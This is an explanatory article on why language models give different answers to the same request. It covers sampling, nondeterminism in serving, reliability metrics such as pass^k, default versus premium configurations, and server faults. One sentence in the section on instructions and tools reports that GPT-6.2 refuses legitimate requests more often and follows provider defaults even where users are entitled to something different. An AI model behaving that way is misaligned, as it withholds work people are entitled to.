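# Average capability and reliability in deployed AI systems, and the case for training models to be consistent

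## Why the same model gives different answers, and how models are usually scored

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini consist of a language model behind a chat window. Most software returns the same output whenever it gets the same input, as people expect of computers, but a language model generally doesn't. Someone who sends it the same question twice will almost always get different wording, and sometimes a different answer.

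Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one short question under six set-ups, with 20 runs (complete attempts at the task) for each. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Given only the question, the model recommended walking in all 20 runs. When Jo added some facts about the user and the car, along with instructions to set out the situation and the task before acting, the model answered correctly in 19 of 20 runs. The wrong answer came from the same question and instructions as the 19 right ones.

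A wider version of the test shows that a single try can mislead. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* tested each model once and then ten more times. Eleven models passed the single try, but only five of those were right in all ten repeats. Of the other six, OpenAI's GPT-5 got seven out of ten and Perplexity's Sonar got none. GLM-4.7 failed the single try and then got six right. The test uses one trick question and comes from a company that sells access to models, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered. Among 10,000 human respondents, 71.5% correctly chose to drive, but that figure reflects disagreement between people, while GPT-5's score reflects one model giving different answers to the same question.

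### How a model picks each token

A model works in tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

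Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A small T stretches the differences between scores, so the favourite wins more often; a large T shrinks them and gives outsiders a better chance. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and by convention the program just takes the top-scoring token every time (greedy decoding).

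*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured, for seven models with downloadable weights, the difference between the log-probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the immediate answer to the car-wash question. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference averaged 2.4 in favour of "drive", the right answer. Since e to the power 2.4 is about 11, a draw between those two words at temperature 1 would give the wrong one about one time in twelve. At temperature 0.5 the difference doubles to 4.8, and the wrong word comes up less than once in a hundred draws, while at temperature 2 it comes up nearly one time in four. These odds also depend on the set-up. Wunderlich, who used a distance of 50 metres and required a written reason, got the right answer from the same model only one time in ten.

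The other six models favoured the wrong answer, "walk", by between 2.2 and 13.8, so turning the temperature down would make them give it more often. Consistency and reliability are therefore separate properties. Consistency is getting the same outcome, right or wrong, when the same task is repeated. Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct results over repeated runs and small changes in the request.

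Sampling one token affects the rest of the answer because the model computes each new token from the text so far. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten in Wunderlich's test. It began one right answer by noting that the car needs to be at the car wash, and one wrong answer by noting that 50 metres takes less than a minute to walk. After either opening, the most likely continuation is an argument that agrees with it.

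### Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in principle the same prompt should give the same text. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

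Language models use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent that sets the scale. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition affects the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In one demonstration, He shuffled the same eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up in each order, and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero. A language model adds up a huge number of products to get each token's score, so the last digits of every score depend on the order of the additions.

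Thinking Machines Lab showed that, when a model generates text, a graphics processor does not add up the results from its parallel cores in whatever order they finish. That had been a common explanation for why the order changes from one request to the next. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, it got exactly the same result every time.

The variation comes from batching. A provider's server processes requests from many users together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. No text passes from one user's request into another's answer, but when the server is busy, the batches are larger, so the additions happen in a different order and the scores round slightly differently. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one ranks first, and the answers diverge from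 that token on. Users can neither control nor see any of this.

He's team then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, which is strong evidence that the team had found the cause. The fix makes the model slower: in a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the same approach that month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also change what a model writes under greedy decoding. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

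### Turns, agents and benchmarks

Each of the Feynman texts came from a single turn, meaning one message from the user and one reply. A conversation is a series of turns in which each reply depends on everything before it. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as searching files or changing records, over many steps. A program called a scaffold carries out those actions and feeds the results back to the model. Each extra step is another point at which two runs can diverge.

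*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes one such divergence in detail. The agent had to add a small feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

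That task comes from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models through the whole benchmark ten times in each of two scaffolds, at the recommended temperature and again at zero. The same agent's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs. Temperature zero never narrowed the spread, and it lowered one model's average in one scaffold, that of DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. Results on individual tasks vary more. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature zero.

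### One run, one score

Published scores usually leave out nearly all of this. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run an agent once on each task and report the fraction it got right, which is standard in papers, model releases and leaderboards. This figure is called pass@1 and estimates the chance that a single run succeeds. It became popular with early code-writing benchmarks, in which a model wrote one short piece of code and there were no later steps that a small difference could affect. Researchers kept using it for agents, whose runs are much longer and cost much more to repeat. The sixty thousand runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' study used more than 25 billion tokens. A single average also gives developers a clear target to optimise, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges before criticising it.

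A better defence of the practice is that averages over many questions are often quite stable. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on the Arabic-language models of the same name, reports running each model three times on each benchmark, with almost 90% of the results varying by less than one point. The exceptions tended to be small benchmarks, of 100 or 180 questions. Between runs, some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and with enough questions these changes mostly cancel out. One run of each model is probably enough to tell whether one is ten points better than another. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each.

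But a user relies on individual answers, not on an average over a thousand questions. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark of particle-physics software tasks, shows that a model's overall score can be stable while its results on individual tasks vary. The leaderboard reports one designated run, but the benchmark's developers also repeated the suite five times for ten models. Overall scores ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, and the standard deviation across repeats was below 0.03 for every model. Yet 49 of the 280 model-task pairs changed between pass and fail in at least one repeat.

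Suppose two assistants each average 80% on a set of ten questions. One gets the same eight right every time and always fails the other two, while the other gets each question right four times out of five. The first is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which two questions to take elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

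Real systems mix the two. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which the university's researchers asked ChatGPT, ten times each, whether research had upheld more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers. By 2025 ChatGPT was right 80% of the time but gave consistent verdicts on only 73% of the hypotheses. Newer models still show the mixture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put simple questions to 18 recent models six times each, at the providers' default settings. On its strictest measure, which requires success on every repeat and every close variant, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others.

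Products already in use have the same problem. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each through an assistant that answers questions by searching product documentation. Asked about sandboxes, which are separate copies of a system for trying things out, the assistant said in one run that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and in another that they can be, "with caution". Both runs had followed the same search steps. They found 185 such pairs of contradictory answers. A customer would see only one answer from a pair and would not be told that the other existed.

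Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* and asked the companies that build models to "jointly optimize model aptitude and reliability". They used "aptitude" to mean a model's near-best score on an instruction over repeated runs, and "reliability" to mean a small gap between its good and bad runs. Reliability matters to someone who gets only one answer because they cannot pick the best of ten attempts.

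Laban and colleagues thought that builders had put a lot of effort into aptitude and should prioritize reliability too. Whether builders should do so depends on how much users lose from bad runs and whether training can improve those runs without making the best ones worse.

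## Best case, average and worst case: the measures and what each one shows

Researchers run each task several times and measure how the results vary, because an average hides these differences. They use several measures of variation, which can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Suppose two imaginary models attempt the same 100 tasks, each run either passes or fails, and p is the chance that a model passes a given task on one run. Model A passes 60 of the tasks every time (p = 1) and fails the other 40 every time (p = 0). Model B has a 60% chance of passing each task on any run (p = 0.6). Both models average 60%, and a leaderboard with one run per task would give them about the same score.

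| Measure | Formula for one task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | mean score (p, if the task is pass or fail) | 60% | 60% |
| Aptitude | 90th percentile of the scores | 60 | 100 |
| Unreliability (U) | 90th minus 10th percentile | 0 | 100 |
| pass@4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 60% | 97.4% |
| pass^4 | p⁴ | 60% | 13.0% |
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² | 1 | 0.04 |

The figures for the two models come from applying the formula to each task and then averaging over the 100 tasks. Raising Model A's overall average to the fourth power instead would wrongly give 13%, when the model passes 60% of the tasks four times out of four.

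### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues score each run from 0 to 100. If N runs of one instruction get the scores S₁ to S_N, the average performance is their sum divided by N. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, the score that only the best tenth of runs exceed, and U is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Suppose a tenth of a model's summaries of some document score above 80 and a tenth score below 45. Its aptitude on that instruction is 80 and its U is 35. (The target that Laban and colleagues propose for U is below 15.)

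These measures suit graded work such as summaries. They are much cruder on pass-or-fail tasks, where the only possible scores are 0 and 100. Four of the six kinds of task in Laban and colleagues' experiment are pass-or-fail. A model that passes a task on 20% of runs and one that passes it on 80% both have an aptitude of 100 and a U of 100. Averaged over many such tasks, U is roughly the share of tasks that the model passes more than 10% but less than 90% of the time. Percentiles also leave out the extremes, so U doesn't reflect a disastrous failure that occurs in one run in twenty.

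### Where pass^k came from

If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers already used this measure, called pass@k, for code-writing models. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) argued that pass@k suits code because automatic tests can pick out a working program, but that customer service needs every conversation to go right. They therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs succeed, which is pᵏ.

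In their benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has to follow the company's written rules and change the right records. It passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models in the main comparison, averaged 61.2% on the 115 shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording varied from run to run.

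GPT-4o's fall from 61% to 25% is much smaller than Model B's behaviour would produce. A model with a 61.2% chance of passing each task would have a pass^8 of about 2%, while one that always passed the same 61.2% of tasks would have a pass^8 of 61.2%. Any model with that average must fall between the two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule for the lower limit, which is that pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k when success rates vary. GPT-4o's failures were therefore concentrated on some tasks, although it passed many others only some of the time.

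Faulty tasks can distort these measures. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that does the task correctly fails every time. This lowers its average and its pass^k, and makes it look more consistent than it is.

### Estimating the two chances

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimates are

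pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose three of five runs succeed and k is 2. Five runs make ten possible pairs. Three of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%, and one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%.

Putting the observed success rate straight into pᵏ gives too high a figure on average. Suppose a task's true success rate is 50% and a researcher runs it twice. The observed rate will be 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The squares of those rates average 37.5%, while the true pass^2 is 25%.

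All these formulas assume that one run has no effect on the next. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that this assumption often fails in real runs. One reason, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), is that an earlier run may change something outside the model, such as a customer's record, that a later run has to work with. Benchmarks can restore the records between runs, but an agent that has refunded the wrong order for a real customer can't start again from the same position.

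### Current results

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 tasks of the same general kind as τ-bench's. The tasks cover shop orders, hotel bookings, car insurance and two sorts of internal staff support. Four of the models make two close pairs on average performance:

| Model | Average | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
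|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, are a real Model A and Model B. Less than a point separates their averages. Yet GPT-6 Astra passed 46% of the tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 13%, while Kimi-K3 passed 94% at least once and GPT-6 Astra 71%. (The pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues publish for the two, 46.9% and 17.6%, are higher because they use the shortcut. They chose it because the standard estimate gives zero to any task with fewer than 20 successes and so can't separate weak models.)

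A model that gets a task right 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of passing a test that requires twenty successes in a row, and at 95% the chance drops to 36%. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, and their simulated customers vary their wording from run to run, so not every failure is the model's fault. But these conditions were the same for every model, so they can hardly explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.

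Scores for different values of k aren't comparable. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses three runs per task and reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. Over 20 runs, the share of tasks Kimi-K3 solved falls by a factor of seven between "at least once" and "every time".

Papers also differ in what they call these measures. *SWE Atlas* calls pass@3 a measure of capability, while *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses that word for the average over single runs. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do. A reader who sees a new model described as "more capable" needs to check which of these the developers measured.

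### Which model suits which job

Model A is the better choice for a company that sends out answers without anyone reading them first. One trial run of each task shows which 60 it can do, and the company can give the other 40 to its staff. Every automated answer will then be right. Testing can't produce a list like that for Model B, because four in ten of its answers will be wrong and the errors could be on any task.

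Model B is better for a programmer with a good set of automatic tests, who can run it until the tests pass. This takes fewer than two tries on average, and four tries are enough for 97% of tasks. Model A solves at most 60% of tasks, however many times the programmer runs it.

That advantage disappears when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A user who gets four answers from Model B and picks one blindly is right 60% of the time, the same as with a single run. Pass@k is therefore useful only where a test or a knowledgeable person can recognise success. Agents' failures are often hard to recognise. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had taken an action meant to change a record and then ended the conversation normally. Most of these would have looked like finished jobs to a customer, who therefore could not achieve Kimi-K3's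 94% by choosing among runs.

Model A's failures are easier to plan around only if users can tell which tasks it will fail. On a task outside the original 100, a user has a 60% chance of getting a right answer from either model, unless Model A's 40 failures visibly have something in common, such as all involving refunds. Asking Model A again doesn't help, and if it repeats the same wrong answer, the user may take that as confirmation. Two runs of Model B give one right answer and one wrong one 48% of the time, and the disagreement is a useful warning.

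Rabanser and colleagues take a stronger position, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They prefer a system that fails predictably to one that fails less often but without warning. The comparison of A and B doesn't establish this, since the two fail equally often. Whether it is worth accepting more failures to make them predictable depends on how much harm an unexpected failure does. In a reactor the harm could be enormous, but someone drafting emails would probably rather have fewer mistakes.

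### Consistent failure

Outcome consistency is one of the twelve metrics in Rabanser and colleagues' framework. If a model passes a task with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The metric divides this variance by 0.25 and subtracts that from 1, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task that the model passes half the time scores 0, and one that it always passes scores 1.

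Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, so a model that always failed every task would score perfectly. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while one with 80.8% accuracy has 0.65. The gap between pass@k and pass^k has the same weakness. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, ran GLM-5.3-Flash three times on each task. In one group of 48 tasks, its pass@3 was 54% and its pass^3 was 31%. In another group of 18, it never succeeded, so both scores and the gap were zero. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean better performance.

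On a single pass-or-fail task, consistency adds nothing to the average. Every model that passes the task 60% of the time has the same variance, 0.24, and the same outcome consistency, 0.04. (Graded tasks are different, because two models can average 60 points with a wide spread or a narrow one.) Over many pass-or-fail tasks, outcome consistency works out as

(2m − 1)² + 4v

where m is the model's average and v is the variance of its success rates from task to task. The first term depends only on the average, so the only new information is in v, which shows how unequally the model's failures fall across the tasks. For Model B, v is zero and the total is 0.04. For Model A, v is 0.24, which adds 0.96 and brings the total to 1. Since pass^2 equals m² + v, anyone who knows a model's average and its pass^2 can calculate its outcome consistency without running anything else.

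### Run-to-run variation and uneven ability

People often call the abilities of language models "jagged", meaning that a model is strong at one kind of task and weak at another. This differs from a gap between a model's best and worst runs. Model A is as uneven across tasks as its average allows but never varies from run to run, while Model B is equally good at every task but varies constantly.

Real models usually vary both between kinds of task and between runs of the same task. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.6% on the shop tasks and 8.3% on car insurance. A company could deal with that difference by not using the model for insurance claims. But on 215 of the 507 tasks, the same model passed some runs and failed others, and no rule about which tasks to give it would remove that inconsistency.

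Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to separate the two statistically. Suppose a researcher runs M tasks N times each and wants to know how well the model does on tasks of that sort in general. The variance of the average score is

v/M + w/(MN)

where v is again the variance between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variation between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both. A researcher who ignores this and counts every run as a separate task will be far too confident. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 percentage points by the correct method and 2.5 by the careless one.

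For pass-or-fail tasks, v and w always add up to m(1 − m). This total is 0.24 for both imaginary models, but it is all v for Model A and all w for Model B. The standard errors that Li and colleagues publish imply that differences between tasks make up about 85% of the total for GPT-6 Astra and a little under half for Kimi-K3. A company using GPT-6 Astra for this kind of work would gain most from finding out which tasks not to give it, while one using Kimi-K3 would have a greater need for a way to check each answer.

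## What typical users receive compared with what a model can do

Researchers who test a model choose its version and settings, write complete instructions and often run it many times. Someone who types a question into a free chat window makes few of those choices and gets one answer, often from a smaller model than the widely publicized one.

Two gaps separate that answer from the best a company's models can do. The configuration gap would close if the user had a better set-up, such as a stronger model, more reasoning or a fuller request. In Jo's car-wash test, extra facts and instructions closed almost all of it. The reliability gap remains even in the best set-up, because a model that can do a task still fails on some runs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for nearly a third of Li and colleagues' tasks.

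A provider can narrow the configuration gap by spending more on each answer, and a user can sometimes narrow it by paying for a better plan or finding the right setting. Narrowing the reliability gap requires changing the model itself or having a way to check its answers.

### Free and paid models

The default model in a product can be far less capable than the best one available, as in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that free users would get a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers would get an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna also became the default on Go, a cheaper paid plan. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), Luna was the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family and the only one free accounts could use.

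In late November, OpenAI brought a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT. Schock reports in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026) that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers got it, but Free and Go users did not, and OpenAI gave no date for when they would. About a week earlier, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model for professional work. The Learning Agency's *The Gap Between AI's Advanced Capabilities And Everyday Use* points out that some of the most striking results come from unreleased models, which no subscriber can use.

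The same model name can refer to different versions. MacRumors (2026) reported that the August update to Sol applied only to ordinary chats and didn't change the version in ChatGPT Work or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that the GPT-6.2 Sol that arrived in November was also a version tuned for the Chat tab. A benchmark score for "Sol" may therefore come from a version that people chatting with ChatGPT don't have.

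A newer model doesn't help equally with everything. According to Schock's summary of OpenAI's system card (the company's description of a model's tests and risks), GPT-6.2 made things up much less often than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported factual errors. The two had similar error rates on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests don't show how often errors occur in everyday use.

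Free users have gained as well. Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, and The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported that it makes 62% fewer factual errors. OpenAI also stopped limiting the number of text chats on the Free and Go plans. The older limits could affect quality too, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explained that Plus and Go users' chats switched to a "mini" version of the model after 160 messages in three hours. Free users' limits could vary with the market and with conditions on OpenAI's systems. A smaller model without message limits may well serve the average user better than a stronger model with them, but it widens the gap between the default model and the best one.

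### Reasoning effort and routing

Many models can vary how much reasoning they write out before they answer. More reasoning generally helps with hard problems, but it takes longer and uses more computing power, so someone has to decide when it is worthwhile.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it left most of the choice of model to a router, a program that selects one for each request. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included how often users switched models and which answers they preferred.

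Before that, users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and very few did. Days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). The figures don't measure whether answers improved, and many everyday questions don't need long reasoning. But people's questions can't have changed much in a few days, so the new defaults probably account for most of the rise. That means many users, including paying ones, had been leaving a better configuration unused.

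Altman expected the use of reasoning to keep growing and wanted to raise the limits on it. He warned that this would require "capacity trade-offs", for example between ChatGPT and developers' programs, or between existing users and new ones (Dataconomy, 2025). Computing power used for one group's longer answers isn't available to another.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users, who would then get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model from a menu. OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice", while Gizmodo interpreted it as a way to cut costs. Both explanations could be true, but according to Altman's figures, people rarely chose reasoning when they had to select it themselves, so most of these users would probably get only the Instant model.

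Users have since gained more manual controls. From August 2026, free users had a "Think" button for harder questions, and Plus and Pro users had a slider with five levels of effort. The Decoder doubted that this would help much, since users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher and the choice of model probably mattered more than the level of effort. Providers also change the presets. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from late October some Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work might find GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort where they previously had GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. The Learning Agency ranks Sol above Terra for technical tasks, so any users switched this way got a model that was weaker at those tasks but set to a higher effort level. The switch could make their answers better or worse, depending on the task.

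### The request, the instructions and the tools

Users often leave out details that a model needs, and Laban and colleagues found that models do worse when those details arrive over several turns. Before the user's first message, the provider of a chat product normally inserts default instructions on matters such as tone, safety and tool use. These can be hard to override. Schock notes that GPT-6.2 follows OpenAI's defaults more closely than its predecessor did, even when users are entitled to something different, and that it refuses legitimate requests slightly more often.

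Tools can matter as much as the model. The Learning Agency gives the example of a teacher who wants a model to collect lesson materials from library and museum websites. Many such sites block automated visitors, so a model without approved access will fail at a job it could otherwise do. Without web search, a model may also describe a service as it was when its training data was collected. Both failures belong to the configuration gap, because giving the same model access would fix them.

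A developer's program usually sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which bypasses the chat product and its default instructions. A test through an API may therefore not show what users see. This became a matter of dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study that tested seven AI chatbots and search tools with popular questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results of an October sample. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in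 four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

The broadcaster NPR reported these findings and the companies' responses, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of the work through an API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

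Anthropic's objection is reasonable in general. The company had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its own website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and an API test would miss that change. But instructions about voting advice wouldn't obviously correct a wrong date, and one of Claude's errors was to give registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The nonprofit's comparison is more relevant, although Bot Mutiny had not reviewed the study's full data. Asking the same questions through the API and the website on the same day, and publishing the answers, would settle the dispute.

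NPR also tested five chatbots itself. All declined at first to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, often because the tester claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI replied that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Figures for Claude suggest that such requests are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that in about 0.01% of those in the United States, users asked whom or what to vote for. However, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, roughly fifty times as many, so the rarity of requests for recommendations does not excuse errors about deadlines.

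A voter could avoid some of these errors by switching from Claude to ChatGPT, so that part of the difference is a configuration gap. ChatGPT's remaining error rate of one in ten could belong to either gap, because the published rates don't separate questions a chatbot always gets wrong from those it gets wrong only some of the time.

### Faults in serving the model

A user with a strong model and a complete request can still get a poor answer because of a fault on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025.

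On 5 August, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sharply increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

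A fault in a small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If a fault independently affected 0.8% of requests, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In practice the errors clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users got one degraded reply after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

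From 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an answer to an English question, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault was in how servers searched for the most probable candidates when picking a token. Anthropic used an approximate search because it was substantially faster, but a software bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could therefore work perfectly on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which was slightly less efficient.

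How much the faults affected users of the same model depended on which company they accessed it through. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms.

Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributes the whole episode to bugs. Its routine evaluations missed the decline because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited how far engineers could search users' conversations for examples. All three bugs count towards the configuration gap, because repairing the servers removed them, but a user who got one bad answer and then a good one could not tell this from a model's ordinary variation between runs.

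### One attempt in a good set-up

Even a user with the strongest model on sale, plenty of reasoning, a complete request and working servers normally gets only one run. Upgrading the subscription plan or changing a menu setting doesn't remove the variation between runs that Li and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues measured.

A provider could run every question four times and show the user the best answer, but that would cost about four times as much, and the answer would take longer if the runs came one after another. The provider would also need a way to identify the best answer.

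### What users report

The largest body of evidence on how users experience AI is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study led by Saffron Huang and published in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, which asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the replies. 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. They talked about AI in general, and other versions of Claude sorted their answers into categories.

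One interview question was whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's hopes or values. People raised unreliability most often, in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Unreliability included invented facts, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so the 26.7% figure doesn't show how many considered unreliability the worst problem. Concern about jobs predicted how someone felt about AI overall better than concern about unreliability did.

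In a separate count of everything people discussed substantively during the interview, 37% said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said that AI helps people make them. Of the five pairs of benefits and harms, this was the only one in which the harm came up more often. Of those who mentioned the harm, 79% had seen it themselves. One researcher recalled answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways".

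The participants were active users of one company's product who chose to be interviewed, so the percentages don't describe the general public. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have made the answers more positive. But the participants had found AI useful enough to keep using it, and 81% said it had already taken a step towards what they wanted, so their complaints are hard to dismiss as uninformed prejudice.

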